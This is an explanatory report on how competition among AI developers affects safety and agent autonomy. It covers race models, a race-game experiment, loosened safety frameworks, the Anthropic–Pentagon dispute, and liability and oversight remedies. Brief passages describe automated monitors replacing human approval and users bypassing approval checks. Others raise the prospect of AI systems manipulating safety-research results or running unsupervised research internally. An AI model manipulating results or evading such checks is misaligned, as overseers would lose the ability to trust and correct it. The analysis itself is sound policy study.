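Adding teams can make the race slightly safer if skill matters enough and each team knows only its own skill. Only the less skilled teams then cut corners, and the best of many teams is rarely one of them.

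### Splitting an industry into more firms

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) examines how firms divide limited resources between speed and safety as they race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could match people at a wide range of mental tasks. Speed raises a firm's chance of being first, while safety work lowers the risk of disaster but delays AGI. When the same total resources are spread over more firms, a larger share goes into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to cause a disaster.

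In the model, achieving AGI is worth the risk to the firm that does so only if the number of firms is below a critical level. Above that level, AGI is so dangerous that its expected value to the firm is negative, yet the firms keep racing. In an article from UChicago Harris (2026), the University of Chicago's public policy school, Dziuda explains that a firm might as well try to win because a disaster would hit it whether or not it took part. Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but it makes AGI safer only when there are few firms.

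In an earlier model by one of the same economists, Polborn (2025), the danger comes from having at least two competitors, and further competitors make all of them less reckless. A second developer therefore adds danger in both models, but the models differ on the effect of a third or fourth.

### How large could the effect be?

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) numerically models a race between three developers. The race starts when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer chooses how much of its computing power to spend on making AI more capable. Slower progress gives safety research more time but also prolongs exposure to AI that is already dangerous. A catastrophe at any one developer destroys the value of all three, and a developer that finishes earlier is more likely to win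 a commercial prize.

| | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Developers choose separately, but speed wins no prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| One rule sets the same pace for all | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The difference comes from how much a month of delay has to reduce the danger before a developer accepts it. Under a common rule, the month only has to make up for later profits, which costs *r*, or 0.25% a month. For each of *N* racing developers, the required reduction in total hazard is:

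N·r + κ·(N − 1)·π

The first term is *N* times as high as under a common rule because a developer counts only one *N*th of the hazard that its own speed adds. The second term is the lost chance of winning the prize, where κ is how much a month's lead improves the odds against a rival (7.5%) and π is the prize's share of the industry's value (one half). With three developers, the total is 0.75% + 7.5% = 8.25% a month, which is 33 times the figure under a common rule. With one developer, the total falls to *r*, so a developer with no rivals would be as careful as the common rule requires.

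The 18 months and the 75% are assumptions that Gan took from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan then chose κ so that the race would match them. The model itself estimates what the developers would do together, and this estimate depends on how much safety research achieves in the extra time. If the race carries a 25% chance of catastrophe instead, a common rule lowers it to about 4%, so the gap shrinks from 69 percentage points to 21. The model explains well why rivals might go much faster than they would together, but it is weak evidence of how much faster real developers are going.

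Racing also cancels some of the benefit of safety work. In the table, every developer spends 5% of its computing power on safety. If all of them had to spend 25%, they would raise capability research from 50% to 75%, and the chance of catastrophe would fall only to 54%. If they also kept to a common pace, it would fall to 4%.

One developer can't reduce the risk much by slowing down alone. In Gan's example, if one developer adopts the 0.06% pace, its rivals cut their research only from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, about a quarter of the reduction a common rule would achieve. Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors also expect rivals to slow down if one firm makes a credible commitment to safety, but the rivals' response in Gan's example is too small to replace a common rule.

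### When two firms can hold back together

The developers in Gan's model choose a pace once and never react to one another. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) let two firms change speed at any time, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing). A firm that races for a year adds one unit to its capability. A safety threshold, which stands for what safety research and institutions can handle, rises by *g* units a year, where *g* is less than 1. Neither firm is in danger while both are at or below the threshold. Once the more capable firm is above it, both face a hazard, λ, of a disaster that permanently ends their profits.

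Before a disaster, each firm earns:

profit = e^(α·own capability − β·rival's capability)

A firm's own progress raises its profit at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers that profit at rate β. Suppose g is 0.5, α is 0.3 and β is 0.1, and the hazard is the same at any distance above the threshold. If both firms race, each firm's own progress adds 30 percentage points a year to its profit growth and its rival's progress subtracts 10, so profits grow 20% a year. If both pace themselves to the threshold, they advance half as fast and profits grow 10% a year.

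Racing therefore gains each firm 10 points of growth in return for facing the hazard. A hazard of 0.1 a year, or roughly a 10% chance of disaster each year, lowers the value of future profits as much as losing 10 points of growth. Above that level, both firms earn more by pacing. In general, joint pacing pays more than joint racing when:

λ > (1 − g)(α − β)

With a discount rate of 25% and a hazard of 0.12, for example, joint pacing is worth 6.7 times current annual profit to each firm, and joint racing 5.9 times. (The discount rate has to be above α − β, or 20%, for the value of racing to be finite at every hazard.)

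But the firms may still race at a hazard of 0.12. Suppose one firm expects the other to race whatever happens. If the two are level, slowing down doesn't reduce the danger, because the rival will cross the threshold anyway. If the firm is ahead, it can wait at the threshold and keep both safe until the rival catches up. Waiting avoids the 12-point hazard but loses the firm 15 points of growth, because its own progress is half as fast and the rival's is no slower. Each firm therefore does better to race if it expects the other to.

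When both firms slow down, each gets back 5 of those 15 points, because its rival's slower progress does it less harm. Each firm therefore has reason to match what it expects its rival to do, whether that is slowing down or racing. Either expectation is self-fulfilling until the hazard reaches (1 − g)α, or 0.15. Above that, a leader gains by slowing down even if its rival is certain to race.

| Hazard per year | What the two firms can sustain from a level start at the threshold |
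|---|---|
| Below 0.10 | Racing, but not permanent pacing |
| 0.10 to 0.15 | Either racing or pacing |
| Above 0.15 | Pacing, but not permanent racing |

These are equilibria in which firms respond only to the current levels of capability and safety. Faster safety progress helps, because firms then give up less growth by holding back. If g were 0.8, the limits would fall from 0.10 and 0.15 to 0.04 and 0.06.

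The firms count only their own profits. At a hazard of 0.08, they both earn more by racing, so they have no coordination problem, even though the public would face a nearly 8% chance of disaster every year. If the firms also counted the public's losses, they would switch from racing to pacing at a lower hazard.

A high hazard also does little to restrain firms that are already far above the threshold, because they would remain exposed to it while they waited for safety to catch up. With a 25% discount rate and a hazard of 0.12, two evenly matched firms would wait only if safety caught up in less than about seven months. At a hazard of 0.2, they would wait up to about two years. If catching up took longer than they were willing to wait, they would race until a disaster occurred.

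### What a firm would do alone

A single firm with the same profit function would also race at any hazard below 0.15, because slowing down would reduce its growth by 15 points and no rival could offset part of that loss by slowing down too. In this example, two racing firms take no more risk than one firm would alone, but more than they would if they decided together.

This result depends on how a rival's progress affects what a developer gains from its own progress. Using a related model, *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) shows that two rivals push technology at least as far as a monopolist would, and further if one rival's progress makes the other's more valuable. Competition for market share can have this effect, because a firm with an equal rival could still win the other half of the market, while a firm with almost every customer has few left to win.

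*Racing to Ruin* assumes that stopping is permanent and that the danger comes only from advancing the technology. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, there is a limit to how far they will advance it. A firm at that limit can stop, knowing that its rival will see this and prefer to stop too.

### Why hidden progress makes restraint harder

Developers can use new models internally before the public or their rivals know about them. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh represent this as a lag of *L* years between building a model and deploying it. Suppose one firm secretly races while its rival advances only as fast as safety does, at a fraction *g* of full speed. The racing firm gains a lead of *L*·(1 − *g*) before the rival finds out. If the lag is one year and *g* is 0.5, the lead is six months of full-speed work. The rival can then start racing too, but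 the first firm keeps its lead and the extra profit until a disaster occurs.

With the same numbers as before, the firms can sustain pacing at a hazard of 0.12 if the lag is shorter than about 3.2 years. At a hazard of 0.105, where pacing is only slightly better than racing, the lag must be shorter than about eight months. Above 0.15 the firms can sustain pacing whatever the lag, and below 0.10 they can't sustain it at any lag.

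This seems to contradict Armstrong and his co-authors, who found that knowledge of rivals makes a race more dangerous. But their teams choose a safety level only once, so a team that learns its rival is close can cut its precautions but can't make its restraint depend on its rival's. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can respond to each other over time, so seeing a rival's progress lets them punish cheating. Real developers also respond to one another over time, which makes the case for openness stronger than the case for secrecy.

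Openness has a drawback even when firms can respond. In one version of the model in *Racing to Ruin*, each firm suspects that the other may be a type that never stops. If trust is low, every equilibrium ends in disaster. If trust is intermediate, the firms may stop early, but slightly faster detection can prevent this because each firm would then rather wait for proof that its rival has stopped. Early stopping becomes possible again once detection is fast enough.

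Gan considers developers that immediately publish every capability finding, which goes much further than revealing how advanced their models are. No developer can then get ahead by moving faster, so they all slow to the pace they would choose together. Gan notes that in practice developers would publish with delays and keep some research private, and that publishing would also help foreign rivals.

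### Does a worse disaster deter anyone?

A higher hazard leads to more restraint in Fudenberg and Koh's models. Tan (2025) reaches the opposite conclusion in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* for a winner-take-all race in which a disaster ruins both the winner and the loser.

Suppose the first firm to release a powerful AI gains $100 billion if it is safe, but there is a 10% chance of a disaster that costs each firm $1 trillion. Releasing first is worth −$10 billion on average ($90 billion from the prize minus $100 billion from the disaster), while letting the rival release first is worth −$100 billion. Each firm would prefer that nobody released the AI, yet each is $90 billion better off releasing first than letting its rival do so. If the disaster were ten times as costly, both options would become worse by the same amount, so going first would still be $90 billion better.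 Tan concludes that higher stakes don't deter firms from racing and that they widen the range of conditions in which firms release AI at an expected loss.

The models disagree because they make different assumptions about whether a firm can reduce the danger by waiting. In Tan's model it can't, because the rival will soon release something just as dangerous. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a leader can keep the most advanced AI within the safety threshold for a while, and its rival may then choose to do the same. Tan's model therefore fits developers that are close together in the race and sure that nobody will hold back. It fits less well when one developer has a clear lead, or when several could hold back together.

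### Reasons to let a rival go first

Winning a race does not always bring a large reward. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) point out in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* that a company that enters a market later can build on the leader's research, learn what customers want and wait until the rules are clearer. Some studies of other industries have found that these advantages often outweigh those of being first. The race may also have no finish line, in which case a developer that falls behind can still catch up. Both possibilities weaken the case for extreme haste, though a developer may still want to stay ahead of its rivals.

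Askell and her co-authors, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, also describe how markets and the law can reward safety. A serious failure can drive away customers, damage a company's reputation, lead to lawsuits and bring stricter regulation. With perfect information and well-functioning markets, companies would invest as much in safety as is best for society. Their leaders and employees may also care about more than profit.

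They expect these incentives to be weaker for AI than for most products, because its quality is hard to judge and it can harm bystanders. The same problems weaken market discipline on deployers. Competition can weaken the incentives further, because a company loses more by delaying. However, they believe that many AI companies would prefer to be safer, so the problem may be how to get them to cooperate. Companies are more likely to cooperate when they trust one another, when they would gain a lot if all showed restraint and lose a lot if none did, and when each gains little by cheating and loses little if others cheat.

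Fear of an unsafe product can even make competitors too slow. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two firms that each decide whether to release an AI system now or test it first. The firm that releases first wins a larger share of the market, which can lead both to release too early. But their systems are built in similar ways, so if one turns out to be unsafe, the other probably is too. When testing reveals little, each firm may wait for its rival to release first and see whether that system proves unsafe. Fewer firms then release early than would maximise their joint profit.

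As the technology becomes more likely to be unsafe, competition first causes firms to release too early and then makes early release too rare. When the risk is high enough, neither firm releases early, whether or not they compete. The model assumes that a firm can withdraw an unsafe system and prevent further harm, so it applies better to faulty products than to irreversible disasters.

### How people behave in a race game

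Direct evidence on how people behave in such races is scarce. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), 338 people played a race game in pairs. In each round, a player chose between a safe move of 1 step and an unsafe move of 1.5 steps, which also had a higher immediate payoff. The game lasted at least five rounds, with a 20% chance of ending after each further round.

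Unsafe moves raised the player's own risk of a setback, which could happen only if she won or tied. The risk rose with the share of her moves that were unsafe, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. In the 90% group, a player who made half her moves unsafe had a 45% risk.

The two main predictions the researchers registered before the experiment were that people would play more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and that people's general attitude to risk would predict their choices. The data supported neither prediction. Players often chose unsafe moves in all three groups.

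Players were also more likely to make an unsafe move if their rival had just made one. When a player was level with her rival and had just played safe, an unsafe move by the rival nearly doubled the odds that she would play unsafe next. Players who made an unsafe move in the first round were more likely to play unsafe later.

The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just played safe, each step a player was ahead lowered their odds of making an unsafe move by about a quarter. This result was barely statistically significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. Among players who had just played unsafe, the estimated effect of a lead disappeared or slightly reversed. Because the researchers looked for these patterns only after seeing the data, a new experiment would have to confirm them.

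Every player had a rival, so the experiment can't show whether people take more risk in a race than they would alone. The setback also affected only the player who took the risk, whereas the disasters in most of the models affect everyone. The results mainly suggest that people in a race copy each other's risks, roughly as Fudenberg and Koh's model predicts when firms expect each other to race.

### Would a faster race mean more autonomy?

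As AI agents get faster, waiting for human approval takes up a larger share of research time, so a developer in a close race has more to gain by removing that step. It could also speed up research without giving its AI systems more autonomy, by buying more computing power or hiring more people. Competition is less certain to favor autonomy in the products a developer sells, because greater autonomy wins customers only if they want agents that act alone, and some may pay more for an agent that asks first.

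If autonomy does speed up research, it could also make it harder for developers to hold back. Suppose agents working without approval double the speed of both capability and safety research in Fudenberg and Koh's example. Racing would then raise profit growth by 20 points more than pacing would, up from 10, so developers would gain from joint pacing only if the hazard exceeded 0.20 a year. If the agents doubled the speed of capability research alone, the hazard would have to exceed 0.30.

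## Have AI companies increased autonomy because of competition?

AI companies have given their systems more autonomy while competing hard with one another, but they might have done the same without rivals. Three kinds of evidence would suggest that competition played a part: a company raising autonomy soon after a rival did, loosening its safeguards and naming rivals as the reason, or losing business because it refused to allow more autonomy. The record from 2025 to late 2026 contains examples of all three. It shows fairly clearly that competition has weakened what companies promise to do about dangerous AI in the future, but much less clearly that competition is why today's products ask for approval less often.

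Timing is the weakest evidence of the three. Suppose five companies each make a big change to their agents once every six months on average, at random times. In the four months before any one company's change, there is a 93% chance that at least one of the other four made a change too. Almost every increase in autonomy would come soon after a rival's, even if no company paid attention to the others.

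A company's stated reason is more informative, although it may blame its rivals rather than admit that a safeguard was expensive or that it couldn't build one. If a company loses business by refusing, other companies have a reason to agree, but they may have agreed for other reasons.

### Better models, user demand or competition?

AI companies may have increased autonomy because their models improved or because users were tired of interruptions, rather than because of competition. Under the break-even rule for checks, a lower error rate makes some checks no longer worthwhile, whether or not a company has rivals. Competition has an effect only if a company grants more autonomy than it would without rivals, or grants it sooner.

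Anthropic's data on Claude Code showed autonomy rising smoothly rather than jumping when new models came out, which suggests that better models aren't the whole explanation. If user demand were driving the change, users would loosen their own settings before companies changed the defaults. Competition would be the best explanation if companies removed checks they still considered necessary, or removed checks before replacements were ready.

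The effects of user demand and competition are hard to separate. A programmer who dislikes approval prompts can put up with them, turn them off or switch to another product. Only switching requires a rival, but the possibility that customers will switch puts pressure on a company to meet their demands, even if few leave.

### From approval prompts to unattended work

Coding products have changed the most:

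| Date | Change | Remaining limits on the agent |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Cursor makes its agent the default mode | The programmer can watch it and review its changes |
| During 2025 | Programmers adopt agents from GitHub and OpenAI that work on a whole task alone | A person reviews the finished change |
| April 2026 | OpenAI introduces automated review of actions in Codex | A sandbox restricts access, and a second AI system judges requests to go beyond it |
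| August 2026 | Anthropic makes automated review the default for new Claude Code sessions on three of its plans | A classifier blocks dangerous actions, and repeated blocks bring back human approval |

In 2025, agents began doing more work between human checks, but a person was still supposed to review the result. In 2026, both companies replaced the person with an automated check for most decisions about individual actions, such as whether to run a command.

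User demand explains Anthropic's change well. Before the company changed the default, many users had already stopped approving individual actions. They bypassed the checks or wrote rules that allowed nearly any command. For users who had bypassed every check, automated review reduced the agent's autonomy.

Anthropic also had an automated reviewer ready to replace the prompts, and in its experiment the reviewer caught far more dangerous commands than people did. If that result holds outside the experiment, the company did not give up safety to keep customers, at least compared with how people used the prompts in practice.

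Competition may still have affected the timing. Anthropic changed its default four months after OpenAI introduced automated review, but Claude Code users could choose the feature before then. A record of managers launching a feature early because they feared losing customers to Codex would be much better evidence than the dates. Autonomy rose over this period, and user demand is the best-supported cause.

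### Promises that depend on rivals

Companies have been more open about competition in their safety frameworks, which set out how they will manage the most serious risks from their models. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three areas of capability that could cause severe harm, including biology and chemistry. OpenAI wrote in *Updating our Preparedness Framework* that it may adjust its requirements if another leading developer "releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards".

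OpenAI attached four conditions. It would first confirm that the risks had really changed. It would also have to announce the adjustment publicly, judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably than the rival's. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism.

The third condition is easier to meet for some dangers than for others. If one company already sells a model that helps people make weapons, a second such model may add little risk, because an attacker needs only one. But each company's autonomous agents can cause their own accidents, so a second company's agents add to the risk. If two companies' agents each have an independent 1% chance of causing a disaster in a given year, the chance of at least one disaster is about 2%. A rival's recklessness is therefore a poor reason for a company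 to give its own agents more autonomy.

Anthropic went further in February 2026, when it revised its Responsible Scaling Policy. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* reports that the original policy committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. The new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates the measures Anthropic plans to take regardless of what other companies do from a more demanding set of recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic wrote of those recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

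Anthropic gave competition as the reason for easing its safety restrictions. It argued that if one developer paused while others continued with weak protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not happened yet, but thought it likely enough to prepare for. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* cites an executive who told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

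Anthropic still promises to delay in some situations, which it lists in an appendix on competitors:

| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| It has a clear lead | Delay as needed until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained |
| All competitors at the frontier have strong safety measures | Match or exceed them, and delay until it can |
| A competitor adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |
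| A close competitor lacks strong safety measures | No promise to delay |

The last row follows from the other three and describes the situation in which competition is most dangerous. The second promise is also harder to trigger than it looks, because it requires strong evidence about every relevant competitor. If there were four competitors, and each independently had an 80% chance of providing that evidence, there would be only a 41% chance that all four did.

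This approach resembles how firms behave in the middle range of danger in Fudenberg and Koh's model, where each firm does best to match what it expects its rival to do. Anthropic says it hopes such commitments will help avoid a race to the bottom. They can help only if other developers make their own safety measures visible.

OpenAI and Anthropic have different defaults when the facts about their rivals are unclear. OpenAI keeps its requirements unless it can confirm that a rival has released a risky system, whereas Anthropic has no obligation to delay unless it can show that it is ahead or that its rivals are safe. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by the blogger thezvi, describes Anthropic's change as dropping its commitment not to release potentially unsafe models even if someone else did so first. The exception is wider than that in one respect, since a rival only has to be close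 to building such a model.

The revision is the best evidence that competition has loosened a safeguard, because Anthropic changed a central commitment and cited rivals as one reason. It had also come to think that fixed lists of required controls were too rigid. Both companies rewrote their frameworks to change what they would do if future models became more dangerous, but the rewrites did not give any agent more autonomy, and OpenAI may never use the permission in its clause. The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* still includes the appendix on competitors.

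### Automating AI research

The two promises to delay in Anthropic's appendix apply only to "highly capable" models. Its working definition is a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one year. Such a model would probably need a great deal of autonomy, because people could not approve each step of its AI research without slowing it down.

AI developers are openly working to automate AI research. OpenAI said in September 2026 that it had met its goal of an automated research "intern" and was aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028. AI systems already do part of the research at OpenAI and Anthropic.

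A target date shows that a company intends to automate research, but not that competition is the reason. A developer with no competitors would also want cheaper and faster research. Competition could still have led the company to choose an earlier date, and a public target may push other developers to set even earlier ones.

The effect of competition is easier to see in the safeguards on automated research. Anthropic recommends that any developer with a model that can do this research should be able to show that even hackers backed by the most powerful states could not use or steal it to cause a catastrophe. The developer should also have a strong argument that the model has no dangerous goals, whether trained in deliberately or by accident. That argument needs unusually careful evidence, because AI systems might by then be doing much of the AI safety research and might be able to manipulate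 the results.

Anthropic's plans for itself are less demanding. It intends to log all critical development activity and have AI search the logs for problems, including suspicious behaviour by employees and AI systems. It also plans ambitious security research and wants at least one outside expert to review its reports. Anthropic, which is automating its research, expects to lead the industry in reducing risk but says it can't guarantee on its own how safe AI this advanced will be, which means the level of safety it can promise depends partly on its rivals.

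### The dispute over autonomous weapons

In early 2026, Anthropic refused to remove a limit on fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without any human involvement. A large customer, the US Department of Defense (which the government now calls the Department of War), wanted the limit removed. The dispute also covered a limit on mass surveillance of Americans.

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the undisputed facts. The department had been using versions of Claude built for national security since March 2025, and in July 2025 it gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms of use had always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. That autumn, the department asked to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic gave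 up most of its restrictions but kept those two.

On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, who heads the department, met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Hegseth praised Claude's capabilities and called the company's concerns understandable. But he said the department had "many other vendors to choose from" that had never raised such concerns, and he gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would either designate it a supply chain risk, which would shut it out of defence work, or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

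In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) refused. He wrote that such weapons "may prove critical for our national defense", but objected that current AI systems were too unreliable to control them. In terms of the break-even rule, the chance of error was too high for a decision in which an error could kill the wrong people. He had offered to work with the department to make the systems more reliable, but it had not accepted.

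The department had said publicly that it did not intend to remove people from targeting decisions, according to Fortune's *Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei a liar with a God complex* (2026). The immediate disagreement was therefore about whether the supplier should set the limit through its contract or the government should set it through law and its own policy.

### Did a rival step in?

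OpenAI reached an agreement with the department on 27 February, the day Anthropic's deadline expired. The contract, described in OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), lets the department use OpenAI's models for "all lawful purposes", but the models may not independently direct autonomous weapons where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". Anthropic's restriction had no such qualification, so OpenAI's wording allows more autonomy wherever the rules don't require human control.

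OpenAI argues that its protections are stronger in practice. Its models run only in the cloud, not on the weapons themselves. The company operates its own safeguards, and its staff with security clearance stay involved. The contract also refers to the laws and policies in force when it was signed, so later changes to them should not loosen it. Anthropic had only a written limit. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the company could not enforce it technically and could not directly see how the department used Claude.

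OpenAI may well have the more enforceable agreement, but its claim that cloud deployment rules out fully autonomous weapons is open to doubt, because a model in a data centre could choose targets and send them to a drone over a network. Preventing this would then depend on the other safeguards.

OpenAI said that it wanted to support the military and calm the dispute, that it had asked the department to offer every AI company the same terms, and that it opposed designating Anthropic a supply chain risk. These statements don't suggest that OpenAI deliberately undercut a competitor on safety. But it did provide an alternative when the department was losing its existing supplier because of Anthropic's refusal.

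In May, the War Department announced agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX, to use their AI on classified networks for "lawful operational use". DW reported that the department had left out Anthropic because of the dispute over safety restrictions.

### How much did refusal cost?

Anthropic lost business by refusing, but competition accounts for only part of the loss. The $200 million agreement would have paid an average of at most $100 million a year. Anthropic feared that the government's penalties would reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, at least twenty times as much.

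The government's penalties went far beyond choosing another supplier. On 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic, even if the work had nothing to do with defence. More than 100 business customers told Anthropic they had doubts about working with it. One partner, whose contract with Anthropic was worth millions of dollars a year, switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration.

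In August, the California judge ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. She noted that the department could choose any AI supplier it liked. In September, a different federal court voted two to one to uphold a separate designation under another law, so the department could continue to remove Claude from its systems (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). In October, Anthropic asked that court to rehear the case, and the litigation was still going on in November (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*).

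Competition made Anthropic easier to replace. If no other company had offered a comparable model, the department would have had to accept Anthropic's limits, force the company to drop them, or do without the model. The penalties are not evidence of market pressure, however, because a company with no rivals could have suffered them too.

Anthropic's treatment after the refusal also suggests that a company with an unusually good product has less to lose by refusing. In April, while the dispute was in court, senior White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on its new model, Mythos, which was especially useful for cybersecurity. The National Security Agency and NASA had started to use it, according to news reports at the time.

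The case is good evidence that one supplier's refusal may achieve little when a customer can turn to others. It doesn't show competition making a company grant more autonomy, because Anthropic kept its limits despite the consequences. OpenAI accepted looser wording but also added technical controls. The pressure for fewer restrictions came from a customer, and rival suppliers strengthened that customer's position.

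### Companies and users that hold back

Competition evidently isn't forcing companies to allow as much autonomy as possible, at least among the firms that use AI. Anthropic found that people gave its models less autonomy than the models could handle, many deployers still keep a person involved, and Klarna and Ford brought people back when AI disappointed them.

But a low level of autonomy doesn't rule out competitive pressure, because the level could still be rising faster than it would without competition. Deployers may also keep requiring human approval for temporary reasons, such as unfamiliarity with the product. Claude Code's users, for example, granted it more autonomy as they gained experience.

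Developers have also delayed or restricted the use of their models. Anthropic first offered Mythos outside the company through a programme for defensive cybersecurity, and briefed government officials beforehand. OpenAI said it had initially stayed out of classified work because its safeguards were not ready. Amodei said Anthropic had given up several hundred million dollars in revenue by cutting off companies linked to the Chinese Communist Party. That decision was about national security rather than autonomy, but it shows that a developer can turn down substantial revenue and stay in business.

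Restricting a model's release is weaker evidence of restraint than it seems, because the developer can still use the model internally. The model may be running experiments and writing code with very little supervision. Anthropic's policy accounts for this possibility by requiring the company's regular risk reports to cover any unreleased model that it uses for "large-scale, fully autonomous research". A developer could therefore be cautious with its products while giving its AI systems more autonomy in the research that determines which companies stay ahead.

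## What could stop competition from rewarding unsafe autonomy?

Some remedies make a firm bear more of the harm its AI systems do. Others set a minimum level of oversight for every firm, restrict autonomy itself, or help rival developers slow down together. Each works only if people outside the firm can find out facts such as who caused an accident or how capable an unreleased model is.

### Making firms pay for the harm

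Liability law raises *s*, the share of a loss that the firm bears. Under strict liability, a firm pays for the harm its product causes even if it was careful, so a court only has to establish the cause and the size of the loss. Under negligence law, the firm pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. The American judge Learned Hand suggested in 1947 that a precaution is reasonable if it costs less than the expected loss it prevents, which is the break-even rule with everyone's losses included. A firm that dropped a $10 check that prevented $70 in expected losses would be negligent, but a victim would have to show what the check cost and what it would have caught. Negligence law also gives a careful firm no reason to run fewer agents, because the firm does not pay for the accidents that still happen.

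Courts have begun to apply existing law to AI systems. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot had wrongly told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. The airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, but a tribunal in British Columbia rejected this and ordered the airline to pay about C$812. In *Mobley v. Workday* (2024), a federal judge in California let a job applicant sue a supplier of software that screens applicants, on the theory that the supplier acted as the employers' agent. The ruling did not decide whether the software discriminated, but it suggests that suppliers of AI systems may be liable as well as the companies that deploy them. Both claimants knew which company to sue, but people harmed by an AI agent often will not.

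New European Union rules on product liability make this somewhat easier. They cover products put on the market from 9 December 2026 and treat software as a product. If technical complexity makes a defect excessively hard to prove, a court can presume the defect exists once the victim shows that it is likely.

Insurance turns an uncertain future loss into a bill the firm pays now. In the earlier example, a fully liable firm expects to lose $100 per action without the check, which costs $10, and $30 with it. An insurer that can see whether the firm checks would charge at least $70 less if it does, so the firm keeps the check. An insurer that can't see this has to charge the same either way, so the firm saves $10 by dropping the check. Making the firm pay part of each loss itself restores some of the incentive. If it pays 20%, the check reduces its expected loss by $14, which is more than the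 check costs.

Insurers have responded to AI in opposite ways. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy terms for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability cover. Specialist firms have started to sell cover for generative AI. Armilla launched a policy for errors by AI tools through Lloyd's of London in 2025, and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company combines insurance for agents with a safety standard and audits. Audits let the insurer see whether a client really checks its agents.

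Liability and insurance can compensate victims only up to the value of the firm's assets and its policy. If a firm with $500,000 and a $2 million policy causes $5 million of damage, its victims recover at most half. Compulsory insurance would help with losses of this size, as it does for cars, but insurers' funds are also limited. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 firms, each with a 0.1% chance a year of a $10 million claim. If the claims are independent, $50 million is enough to pay them in all but about one year in 1,700. But if all the firms use the same model and a flaw in it leads to claims against all of them in the same year, the insurer needs $10 billion.

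The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has proposed that courts award punitive damages for smaller accidents that could have been much worse. If there were one $10 billion disaster for every 100 accidents costing $1 million, an extra $100 million in damages for each small accident would make the firm account for the cost of the disaster before it happens. But a court would have to estimate that ratio with very little evidence, and many firms couldn't pay $100 million.

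### Requiring human oversight

A legal minimum helps most where firms would like to keep a check but would lose business to rivals that dropped it. If every firm has to pay for the check, all of them can raise their prices to cover it.

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act sets such a minimum for "high-risk" systems, which include those that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness, and AI built into some regulated products. Their design must let people oversee them effectively while they are in use, to reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Oversight must match the system's risks, level of autonomy and context, according to the text in activemind.legal's *Article 14*. People must be able to monitor, interpret and override the system, and must be aware that they may rely on it too much, according to a summary on the European Commission's *Article 14* page. For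 remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, at least two competent people must verify critical decisions, with some exceptions for policing and border control. The article does not generally require a person to approve each action, so a deployer could comply by monitoring an agent and interrupting it when necessary.

These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law postponed them. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) shows that this law took effect less than a week before the deadline. Article 14 will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses on the Act's high-risk list and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*.

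*The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that automation complacency makes better systems harder to supervise. The post goes too far in claiming that Article 14 doesn't acknowledge the problem, since the law mentions over-reliance. But telling people about over-reliance may do little to prevent it, and most testers in Anthropic's experiment approved a clearly dangerous command.

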